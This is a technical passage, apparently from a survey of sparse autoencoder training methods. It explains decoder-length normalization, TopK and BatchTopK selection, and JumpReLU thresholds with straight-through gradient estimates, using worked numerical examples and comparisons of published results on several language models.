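The loophole exists because the L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations. An L0 penalty counts active latents, so halving an activation does not change the penalty. A JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold, so the threshold must be rescaled along with the encoder vector to keep the same latents active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues nevertheless trained their JumpReLU SAEs with unit-length decoder vectors. They later found that removing the constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, though they had not fully explored the other consequences.

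Penalties that only approximate a count of active latents can still be lowered by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors, unless they include the decoder length. In January 2025, Anthropic described JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty proportional to tanh(4f‖**d**‖) for each latent, where f is the activation and **d** is the decoder vector. When the activation and decoder length are both 1, the tanh is almost exactly 1. If the penalty left out the decoder length, shrinking the activation to 0.01 and lengthening the decoder vector to 100 would reduce the tanh to about 0.04. Anthropic therefore kept the length in this penalty and in a small extra penalty meant to prevent dead latents.

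A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but decoder length can still affect which latents it keeps. Suppose the input, after subtracting the decoder bias, is (3, 4), and the SAE may keep one latent. Latent A has a pre-activation of 3 and the decoder vector (1, 0). Latent B has a pre-activation of 2 and the decoder vector (0, 2). Ordinary TopK keeps A because 3 is greater than 2, which gives the reconstruction (3, 0) and a squared error of 16. Keeping B would give (0, 4) and a squared error of 9.

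He et al. avoid this problem by ranking latents by their activation multiplied by their decoder length. In the example, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so the SAE keeps B. Rescaling a latent does not change its score, so the decoder vectors can have any length. They used this method to train SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

Many other TopK SAEs use fixed lengths. Gao and colleagues consider normalization optional for TopK, but they used it in all their TopK runs because it slightly reduced the squared error on GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents and 32 active per token. This result is compatible with the Llama Scope approach, because they did not test free lengths with length-weighted ranking. Part of the gain from normalization may come from ranking latents by how much they contribute.

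*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still resets every decoder vector to length 1 after each update. Its TopK SAEs have four times as many latents as the activation vectors have entries.

Fixing the length of the decoder vectors can also change the effect of other terms in the loss. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the encoder and decoder weights. If this penalty uses the squares of the weights and every decoder vector has length 1, the decoder's part of the penalty is constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder. The same penalty coefficient can therefore have different effects in SAEs with fixed and free decoder lengths.

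### Folding the lengths into the encoder

Free lengths make a trained SAE harder to read, since an activation of 2 means little without the length of the decoder vector. Researchers therefore usually move the lengths into the encoder after training. For each latent i, with encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ and encoder bias $b_i$, the new parameters are

$$\mathbf{w}_i'=\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\,\mathbf{w}_i,\qquad b_i'=\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\,b_i,\qquad \mathbf{d}_i'=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2}.$$

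The decoder bias stays the same. For the rescaled latent from the start of this section, whose decoder vector has length 2, these formulas restore the encoder vector from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.8), the encoder bias from −0.05 to −0.1 and the activation from 2.45 to 4.9.

For a ReLU SAE, folding changes neither the reconstruction nor the set of active latents. The same is true for a JumpReLU SAE if each latent's threshold is also multiplied by its decoder length. A TopK SAE trained with Llama Scope's ranking can switch to ordinary TopK after folding, because the new pre-activations already include the lengths. But folding can change the output of a TopK SAE trained with free lengths and ordinary ranking. In the example with latents A and B, folding raises B's pre-activation from 2 to 4, so the SAE keeps B instead of A.

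Folding is useful even when training is meant to keep the lengths at 1, since the last update can leave them slightly above or below 1. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) normalizes decoder vectors throughout training and folds the remaining differences in length into the encoder at the end.

Decoder lengths matter most when researchers steer the subject model by adding a latent's decoder vector to the activations. Adding one unit of a latent with decoder length 2 moves the activations 20 times as far as adding one unit of a latent with decoder length 0.1. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore advises recording decoder lengths when comparing SAEs.

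## TopK and BatchTopK: setting the number of active latents directly

With an L1 penalty, researchers who want about 32 active latents per token have to train several SAEs with different values of λ and keep the one that comes closest. The TopK activation function keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the number of active latents in advance and don't need a sparsity penalty.

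### The TopK encoder and its gradients

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the method for images of handwritten digits and toys. Their network used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. Gao and colleagues adapted it to language models, with separate weights:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 .$$

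The decoder is the same as in the 2023 recipe, but the encoder has no bias of its own. Adding one on GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents and k = 32, made training converge slightly faster but did not change the final error. The team's code also applies a ReLU, but this makes almost no difference because the k largest pre-activations are nearly always positive.

On each token, only the k selected latents learn. If **e** = **x** − **x̂** is the reconstruction error, the gradients for a selected latent with encoder vector **w** and decoder vector **d** are

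$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{d}_i}=-2f_i\,\mathbf{e},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{w}_i}=-2(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d).$$

Latents that are not selected get a gradient of zero. The decoder bias is added to every reconstruction, so it gets a gradient on every token. Selecting the top k has no gradient because a small change in the weights usually leaves the same latents selected.

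For example, suppose four latents have decoder vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the encoder recovers each latent's true strength. Token A has pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.2. With k = 2, the SAE keeps the first two latents, and the squared error is 3² + 0.2² = 9.04. Keeping the third latent would remove nearly all of this error, but that latent gets no gradient. The update instead tilts the first two decoder vectors toward the third. If the three features often occur together, a k that is too small may blend them. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines this problem.

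A latent that never ranks among the top k doesn't learn. Makhzani and Frey observed these dead units in 2013. Gao and colleagues added the AuxK loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

Ranking latents by a single encoder pass can also pick the wrong ones, since similar decoder vectors raise each other's pre-activations. Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which this cannot happen. Suppose the input is an exact combination of k decoder vectors of length 1, the encoder uses the same vectors, and μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two vectors in the dictionary. The encoder finds the right k latents if

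$$k\mu\le\frac{z_{\min}}{2z_{\max}},$$

where $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest true strengths among the k. With μ = 0.01 and a strongest latent four times as strong as the weakest, this holds for k up to 12. A single pair of latents with a similarity of 0.5 voids the guarantee for every k above 1. Wide dictionaries often contain such pairs, so the theorem explains why the method can work but doesn't ensure that it will on a language model.

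### How TopK compares with ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs

Gao and colleagues compared TopK, ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They tried five L1 coefficients and four learning rates for the ReLU SAEs, and similar ranges for the ProLU and Gated SAEs. With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs therefore also avoid the extra reconstruction error of standard L1 training, but TopK SAEs are simpler to tune.

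TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary width. At an L0 of 128, error fell faster for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs as width increased. The team could not get ReLU SAEs to an L0 of exactly 128, so it estimated their error at that point by interpolating between runs.

TopK's advantage was even larger when measured by the effect on GPT-2's predictions. With 131,072 latents, replacing GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss less for TopK than for any of the alternatives, including Gated SAEs. At an L0 of 128, this held even when the squared error was the same. Results on GPT-4 also favored TopK, but the team was less confident in those runs.

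Some evidence suggests that TopK latents are also easier to describe than ReLU latents. The team used an automated method called Neuron to Graph, which summarizes a latent as a set of short token patterns. The patterns captured a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. This suggests that TopK latents have fewer stray weak activations, because TopK sets them to zero. But the method can express only very simple patterns, so it provides little evidence about latents for more abstract concepts.

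### Using more latents than in training

After training, a researcher can change k without changing the weights. Gao and colleagues found that the error of a TopK SAE keeps falling as k increases slightly above its trained value, then rises substantially at larger values. The effect on the subject model's predictions is milder.

A likely reason is that latents ranked below k on a token get no gradient there, so they aren't trained to improve that reconstruction. They may also repeat what the stronger latents already contribute. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors in a reconstruction rises toward the lower-ranked latents.

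The remedy in the GPT-4 work is Multi-TopK, which adds a second reconstruction loss with a larger k:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}=\mathcal{L}(k)+\tfrac18\,\mathcal{L}(4k).$$

An SAE with k = 32 then also learns to reconstruct with 128 latents, and the loss for that reconstruction gets one eighth of the weight. This stopped the error from rising when more than k latents were used, but made reconstruction with k latents slightly worse.

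Multi-TopK also makes it safer to replace TopK with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. After ordinary TopK training, a threshold gives the same error as TopK while the average L0 stays below the trained k, but a higher error above it. After Multi-TopK training, the two give nearly the same error both below and above k.

### The cost of finding the largest values

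TopK has to compare pre-activations with each other, whereas a ReLU can process each one separately. *Approximate Top-k for Increased Parallelism* (Key, Ribar and colleagues, 2024) explains why this comparison is slow on a GPU. Parallel threads have to coordinate to find the k largest entries of a long vector. Approximate algorithms reduce this coordination by splitting the vector into buckets and taking the largest few values from each bucket independently. If more than k values remain, they run an exact search on those. The result is wrong when a bucket contains more of the true top k than the algorithm takes from it.

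*A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) gives a formula for the number of buckets needed by a 2022 algorithm that keeps only the largest value in each bucket. If the largest values are spread randomly over the vector, finding an expected share r of the true top k takes about (k − 1)/(1 − r) buckets. For k = 64 and r = 95%, that is 63/0.05 = 1,260 buckets. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, each bucket would hold about 104 latents, and the exact search would run on 1,260 values. The errors would fall mostly on the weaker of the 64 latents, since a latent is missed only when its bucket contains a stronger one.

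Key and colleagues did not test SAEs, but one of their tasks is similar in size. Selecting the 256 most likely next tokens from the 128,256 in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary became two to four times as fast with good recall.

### Sharing the budget across a batch

TopK uses k latents for every token, even though some tokens carry much more information than others. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation and suggested constraining the average number instead. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, did so by selecting latents from a whole batch at once:

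1. Compute the pre-activations of all m latents on all n tokens in the batch.
2. Put the n × m values in one pool and keep the n × k largest.
3. Set the others to zero, decode each token as usual, and train on the reconstruction error plus the AuxK loss.

TopK and BatchTopK give different results on a batch containing token A from the earlier example and a token B with pre-activations of 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With k = 2, each method can keep four values across the two tokens. The decoder vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values.

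| | Kept on token A | Kept on token B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5, 4 | 2, 0.5 | 9.04 + 0.10 = 9.14 |
| BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.04 + 0.35 = 0.39 |

TopK keeps B's 0.5 and drops A's 3, while BatchTopK does the reverse. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act here as the penalty for each additional active latent. TopK has a separate penalty for each token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

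With 65,536 latents and 4,096 tokens, the pool has about 270 million values. In *Prof-K*, Dziarmaga, Struski and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 to 262,144 latents on GPT-2 XL and found that PyTorch's standard selection took 18% to 25% of the time of each training step. Their algorithm estimates a conservative cutoff from a small random sample, discards everything below it in one pass, and runs an exact search on what remains. If the cutoff is unsuitable, the algorithm draws a new sample, so the result is always exact. Using this algorithm made whole training steps 1.20 to 1.30 times as fast.

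### Replacing the batch with a threshold

With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the same sentence could get different latents each time. To avoid this in use, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a single threshold after training. They record the smallest positive activation in each of many batches, average these values to get θ, and set every activation below θ to zero. This is a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent. The JumpReLU SAEs of the next section instead learn a threshold for each latent by gradient descent.

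The number of active latents can change at this step. Suppose a second batch contains token B and a token C with pre-activations of 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The four largest values in this batch are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.4, so B now has two active latents instead of one. The smallest surviving values in the two batches are 2 and 0.4, and their average gives θ = 1.2. With this threshold, A has three active latents, B has one and C has none. The two batches therefore have five active latents in total, counting B twice, compared with eight in training.

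Batches of thousands of well-mixed tokens should have much steadier cutoffs than these. Balagansky and colleagues tested a fixed threshold on Gemma 2 2B SAEs with 65,536 latents, set so that 64 were active on average. Compared with keeping exactly 64 on every token, the threshold raised the share of variance explained by the BatchTopK SAE by 0.0013 and lowered the share explained by an ordinary TopK SAE from 0.8577 to 0.8511.

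Giving each latent its own threshold can cause a larger mismatch between training and use. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of BatchTopK that works on all layers of Qwen3-8B-Base at once. They set each latent's threshold to its smallest surviving activation, averaged over the training batches. The average number of active latents per token fell from 360 in training to 289 in use, and the share of variance left unexplained rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. The averages excluded batches in which the latent never fired, so the thresholds were too high, especially for latents that rarely fire.

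*MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this bias by calibrating each latent's threshold on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as it did under batch selection. Its count of which latents fire together required reproducible activations.

### How BatchTopK performed

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens for each. The GPT-2 dictionaries had 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and the Gemma dictionaries had 16,384. With 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK generally had lower normalized error than TopK and a smaller rise in prediction loss. It also did better at the other values of k they tried, 16 and 64.

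BatchTopK's results were more mixed against JumpReLU. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and caused a smaller rise in prediction loss at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstruction error was always lower, but the rise in prediction loss was smaller only at k = 16. BatchTopK is still easier to set up, because JumpReLU SAEs reach a chosen L0 only through trial and error with the penalty coefficient.

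In the BatchTopK SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the beginning-of-text marker, which carries little information. This supports the explanation that BatchTopK improves results by shifting active latents to the tokens that need them.

Training with a varying number of active latents also seems to help an SAE use more of them after training. Balagansky and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with 128 active latents, without the extra loss term that Multi-TopK requires, and found that it kept improving as they raised the number to 512.

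In the original experiments, Bussmann and colleagues did not measure whether BatchTopK's latents were interpretable, but assumed that they would resemble those of TopK. Their widest dictionary was small compared with those in the GPT-4 work, so the results don't show whether BatchTopK's advantage over TopK grows or shrinks with width.

### Relaxing other constraints

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, independently developed essentially the same method as BatchTopK and called it Mutual Choice. The paper treats the pre-activations as a table with one row per token and one column per latent, and the SAE keeps a fixed number of cells. TopK must keep k cells in every row, while Mutual Choice can keep cells anywhere in the table. Feature Choice instead fixes the number of cells kept in each column, so every latent fires in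 every batch and none can die.

Giving every latent the same quota can increase reconstruction error. If tokens A and B are the whole batch and every latent must fire once, all four latents fire on A, where they are stronger, and none fire on B. This gives a squared error of 4.35, compared with 0.39 for BatchTopK. Ayonrinde instead gives common latents larger quotas, following the distribution of firing rates in existing SAEs, and uses Feature Choice only to fine-tune SAEs that began training with Mutual Choice. On GPT-2 small, with dictionaries 4 to 32 times as wide as the residual stream, both methods recovered more of the prediction loss than TopK at the same sparsity.

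Other variants change different parts of the method:

- *AbsTopK* (2025) drops the requirement that activations be positive. It ranks pre-activations by absolute value, so one latent can represent two opposite concepts.
- Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let latents carry over from earlier tokens. BatchTopK selects about 20 new activations per token, and each latent adds them to a running value that fades at a learned rate. With 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction remained competitive with standard SAEs. But the decoder reads the running values, so more than 20 latents contribute to each reconstruction.
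- *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) brings back a sparsity penalty, applied before the TopK step, in SAEs for vision models.

### Training for every budget at once

HierarchicalTopK removes the need to choose a single k. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ is the reconstruction from a token's j strongest latents, the loss is the average error over all budgets up to a maximum K:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\rVert_2^2 .$$

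For token A and K = 2, the squared error is 25.04 with one latent and 9.04 with two, so the loss is their average, 17.04. The strongest latent is in every term of the sum and the weakest is in only one, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct as much of the input as possible with its strongest few latents.

Balagansky and colleagues trained one such SAE with K = 128 and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At 32, 64 and 128 active latents, it matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for each number, as well as JumpReLU SAEs. An ordinary SAE trained with k = 128 does worse at smaller k, partly because many of its latents then almost never fire. The hierarchical SAE kept more of its latents in use.

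The hierarchical SAE also got almost the same automated interpretability scores with 128 active latents as with 32, while TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower with 128. The scores come from a language model judging explanations, without human raters, and the experiments cover only one subject model.

The additional computation is small because a running sum gives all the reconstructions in one pass. With equally optimized code, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for TopK. Computing the error only at every eighth budget gave equally good results. However, the benefit ends at K, and BatchTopK did better above 128 active latents.

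### Sharing the budget across layers

Zhuo and colleagues apply a shared budget to cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use these transcoders to trace how a language model computes an answer.

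The simplest way to use TopK here is to keep the same number of latents in each layer. Cross-Layer TopK instead pools the latents of all layers and keeps the strongest for each token, ranking them by activation times the combined length of their decoder vectors. Each token has the same total number of active latents regardless of the rest of the batch, so no threshold needs to be estimated after training.

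The team tested sharing the budget across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 latents per layer and 360 active latents per token. Keeping 10 latents in every layer left 27.64% of the variance unexplained, and sharing the budget reduced this to 27.07%. BatchTopK did slightly better during training, but its thresholds made it worse at inference. A JumpReLU version left 32.17% unexplained with 452 active latents. It was sensitive to the penalty coefficient and ended with 41% of its latents dead, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

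Cross-Layer TopK gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 active latents and the last layer fewer than one on average. Reconstruction improved in the first 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. This allocation also helped with tracing computations. On 100 prompts, the share of influence on the model's prediction that passed only through latents, without going through unexplained error, rose from 0.577 to 0.617.

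## JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each latent

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, whereas BatchTopK ends up with one threshold for all of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU SAEs in July 2024, three months after Gated SAEs, and replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active latents.

### The activation function and its loss

For a latent with pre-activation z and a positive threshold θ,

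$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 1, a pre-activation of 0.9 becomes 0 and one of 3 stays 3. A Gated SAE with shared encoder directions can compute the same function, so the main novelty is the training method. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0 ,$$

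where $\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0$ is the number of latents active on the token.

This penalty causes no shrinkage. Suppose the input is a decoder vector of length 1 multiplied by a true strength a. If the latent fires with activation f, the loss is (a − f)² + λ, which is lowest at f = a, where it equals λ. If the latent does not fire, the loss is a². The latent should therefore fire only when a² is greater than λ, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 2, the threshold is √2, about 1.41. If the true strength is 3, the latent should fire with activation 3, which gives a loss of 2 instead of 9. An L1 penalty with the same λ would lower that activation to 2. If the true strength is 1, the latent should not fire, because the loss is 1 without firing and at least 2 with it.

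*AbsTopK* generalizes this result by showing that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each exactly solve a small problem of this kind, with different sparsity penalties. An SAE encoder then amounts to one step of an iterative sparse-coding algorithm, with learned weights that partly make up for the missing steps.

In a real SAE, latents overlap and the encoder makes mistakes, so the best threshold can differ from one latent to the next.

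### Why the threshold gets no ordinary gradient

Like the bias in ProLU, the threshold has zero gradient on almost every token, because a small change in it usually alters neither the latent's output nor the number of active latents. When a token's pre-activation exactly equals the threshold, the output jumps and has no finite derivative.

The L0 penalty gives the encoder and decoder weights no gradient either, but this does no harm. Those weights learn only to reconstruct the input, as in a TopK SAE. The thresholds control sparsity, so they still need a training signal.

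Rajamanoharan and colleagues get the threshold's gradient from the expected loss, which is the average over all tokens. Raising a threshold slightly sets the latent to zero on the few tokens whose pre-activations were just above the old threshold. The loss on each of those tokens jumps, but the average changes smoothly.

Suppose the threshold rises from θ to θ + δ, where δ is very small, and let p(θ) be the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at θ. The latent then falls silent on a share p(θ)δ of tokens. On each of them, the penalty falls by λ. The reconstruction also loses the contribution θ**d**, so the error vector changes from **e** to **e** + θ**d** and the squared error rises by 2θ **d**·**e** + θ²‖**d**‖². Adding the two effects and dividing by δ gives

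$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta}=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{e}+\theta^2\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2^2\;\big|\;z=\theta\,\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p(\theta).$$

The expectation covers only tokens at the threshold. In the one-latent example, **e** is zero when the latent fires and **d** has length 1, so the gradient is (θ² − λ)p(θ). It is negative when θ is below √λ and positive when θ is above √λ, so gradient descent moves the threshold toward √λ, the value the direct comparison gave.

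### Estimating the gradient from a window of tokens

A batch will almost never contain a pre-activation exactly equal to θ. Training therefore uses the tokens whose pre-activations fall inside a window of width ε centered on θ. A straight-through estimator does this by giving the backward pass a substitute derivative. Inside the window, the derivative of the latent's output with respect to θ becomes −θ/ε, and the derivative of its contribution to the count becomes −1/ε. Outside the window, both are zero. For a batch of N tokens, ordinary backpropagation then produces

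$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{|z-\theta|<\varepsilon/2}\big(2\theta\,\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})-\lambda\big).$$

For example, suppose the single latent has λ = 2, θ = 1 and ε = 0.2, and that in a batch of 1,000 tokens, five pre-activations lie just below 1 and five just above. On the five tokens below the threshold, the latent is off and the error along **d** is about 1, so each token adds 2 × 1 × 1 − 2 = 0. On the five above, the error is zero and each token adds −2. Dividing the sum, −10, by 1,000 × 0.2 gives a gradient of −0.05. The exact formula gives the same value, since the density near the threshold is 10/(1,000 × 0.2) = 0.05 and (1² − 2) × 0.05 = −0.05. Because the gradient is negative, the next update raises the threshold.

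Statisticians call this kernel density estimation, and ε is its bandwidth. If ε is too small, the estimate is noisy. With ε = 0.02, about one token from the example would fall inside the window. The estimate would be 0 if that token lay just below the threshold and −0.1 if it lay just above. If ε is too large, the estimate is biased, because it includes tokens that a small change in the threshold would not affect. With ε = 1.8, the window would run from 0.1 to 1.9 and include many weak pre-activations caused by interference.

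Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a range of window widths and chose 0.001, with the subject model's activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. They also initialized the thresholds at 0.001. These settings worked on models ranging from a single layer to Gemma 2 9B. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, smoother weightings such as a Gaussian gave similar results to a window with sharp edges.

To keep the estimate valid, the SAE learns the logarithm of each threshold, so the threshold stays positive. It also applies a ReLU to the pre-activations first, because a window around a very low threshold could otherwise extend below zero and include negative values.

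Latents fire so rarely that even a well-chosen window may contain few tokens. A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement of the method suggested combining the counts from several recent training steps to reduce the noise.

The thresholds and ε also depend on the scale of the activations. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, found SAE training very sensitive to differences in scale between models and layers. Dividing the activations by their overall standard deviation made training stable again.

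### How JumpReLU compares with Gated and TopK SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with the Gated and TopK SAEs described earlier, all with about 131,000 latents. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point all had converged. They mainly measured the rise in the model's prediction loss.

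At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently raised the loss less than Gated SAEs. They did as well as TopK SAEs, and often slightly better. Google DeepMind called the method "(narrowly) state of the art" when announcing it. JumpReLU also takes less compute to train, since it needs neither the auxiliary term of a Gated SAE nor TopK's search for the largest values. It has more high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs, but no more than TopK SAEs.

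The team tested interpretability with human raters and with a language model. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, without knowing the SAE's type. The SAEs had average L0 values near 20, 75 or 150. The raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent mostly responded to a single concept. The answers were similar for all three types of SAE, but with only 135 ratings per type, a difference of several percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

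For the automated test, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token. The test covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and measured the correlation between predicted and real activations. The mean correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but the differences between latents from the same type of SAE were much larger. A JumpReLU SAE with random weights scored far lower, though still above zero. Gemini made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, so the scores don't show how well the explanations would work on new text.

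These results come from one subject model. The team reports very similar results from preliminary experiments on the Pythia models but did not publish them.

### Aiming at a chosen L0

A straight-through estimator also works with other penalties on the count. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this to train SAEs toward a chosen L0, which avoids the search for a suitable λ:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2 .$$

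If the target is 50, a token with 60 active latents has a penalty of 0.04λ, and a token with 50 has none. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with λ = 1, the trained SAEs had L0 values close to their targets. Their trade-off between L0 and prediction loss was similar to that of SAEs trained with the ordinary JumpReLU loss.

As written, the penalty applies to each token separately. If the target is 50, tokens with 30 and 70 active latents meet it on average, but each has a penalty of 0.16λ. The loss therefore discourages the SAE from using more latents on tokens that carry more information, although the ability to do so is the main benefit of BatchTopK over TopK. A penalty on the batch average would avoid this.

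The target is also a soft constraint. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a penalty of this form in SAEs that add random noise to the pre-activations. In the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203 instead of the intended 256, because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30% above the target. TopK and BatchTopK kept L0 fixed throughout.

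Another option is to keep the ordinary penalty and adjust its coefficient, λ, during training. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a controller that changes λ until the SAE reaches the desired L0.

### Anthropic's version

In January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe that keeps the JumpReLU activation and the window but changes much of the rest:

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Anthropic |
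|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each latent | λ if active, otherwise 0 | λ tanh(4f‖**d**‖) |
| What the penalty trains | Thresholds only | Thresholds, encoder and decoder |
| Scale of the activations | Mean squared length of 1 | Average length of √n |
| Window width ε | 0.001 | 2 |
| Rise of λ from zero | First 40 million tokens | Whole training run |
| Decoder lengths | Fixed at 1 | Free |

Like the tanh penalty that Anthropic shelved in 2024, this one mainly affects weak activations. With a decoder vector of length 1, its slope is about 3.4λ at an activation of 0.1 and 0.005λ at an activation of 1. With λ = 20, which Anthropic suggests as a default, activating a single latent lowers the total loss only if the latent's true strength exceeds about 4.5. The tanh is almost flat there, so the penalty hardly shrinks latents that are worth keeping.

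Anthropic says that its gradient passes through the straight-through estimator to all parameters, while the 2024 method used the estimator only for the thresholds. In the published formulas, both methods use the same derivative of JumpReLU with respect to the pre-activation, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The difference comes from the penalty. The 2024 method penalizes the number of active latents, which gives the weights no gradient. Anthropic's tanh penalty depends on each latent's activation and decoder length, so it can also push the encoder and decoder toward sparsity.

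The two window widths are not directly comparable because the activations have different scales. For a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions, √n is about 60, so a width of 0.001 in the original recipe corresponds to about 0.06 in Anthropic's. Anthropic's width of 2 is still about 33 times as wide. By the reasoning above, the wider window should make the threshold gradients less noisy but more biased.

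Anthropic's recipe also raises λ gradually over the whole training run, whereas in the original recipe λ reached its final value after 0.5% of the 8 billion training tokens. Anthropic's recipe also includes a small extra loss and a special starting value for the encoder biases to help prevent dead latents.

Anthropic says it has not extensively ablated these choices, and it published no comparison with the original recipe, so its results don't show which changes matter.

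### How easily the two versions train

David Chanin, an SAE researcher at University College London, tried both versions in 2025 and found the original very hard to train. L0 hardly fell, and raising λ seemed to have no effect, until the SAE had trained on more than a billion tokens. A successful run took about 2 billion tokens. Chanin never got the original to work on a toy model. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to λ much as it does in an L1 SAE. That version also needed far fewer tokens and worked on toy models.

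This is one researcher's experience, but the published settings may explain the slow start. The original recipe trains the logarithm of each threshold with a learning rate of 0.00007, and an Adam step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate. Even if every step raised the threshold, a tenfold increase would take about 33,000 steps, or 135 million tokens at the original batch size. Progress should be slower in practice because many batches contain no tokens inside a latent's narrow window. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens, enough that a slow start doesn't affect the final result.

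*Sparse but Wrong* provides more systematic evidence about Anthropic's version. Its toy model has 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. The SAE's L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ, which suggests that λ may need less careful tuning than expected. However, the toy model's features are perpendicular, and nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model.

### Choosing between JumpReLU and BatchTopK

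The gradient formula shows why separate thresholds could help. Suppose λ = 2 and two latents, A and B, each have a threshold of 2 and a decoder vector of length 1. Whenever A's pre-activation is 2, its feature is present with strength 2. Silencing A on such a token would raise the squared error by 4, which is more than λ, so training lowers A's threshold. When B's pre-activation is 2, its feature is present with strength 2 only half the time, and interference causes the pre-activation the other half. Silencing B would raise the error by 4 on half of these tokens and lower it by 4 on the other half. The average change is zero, which is less than λ, so training raises B's threshold.

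BatchTopK treats the two latents' pre-activations alike. Lowering B's encoder bias could make B fire less often, but would also lower its activation on the tokens where the feature is present.

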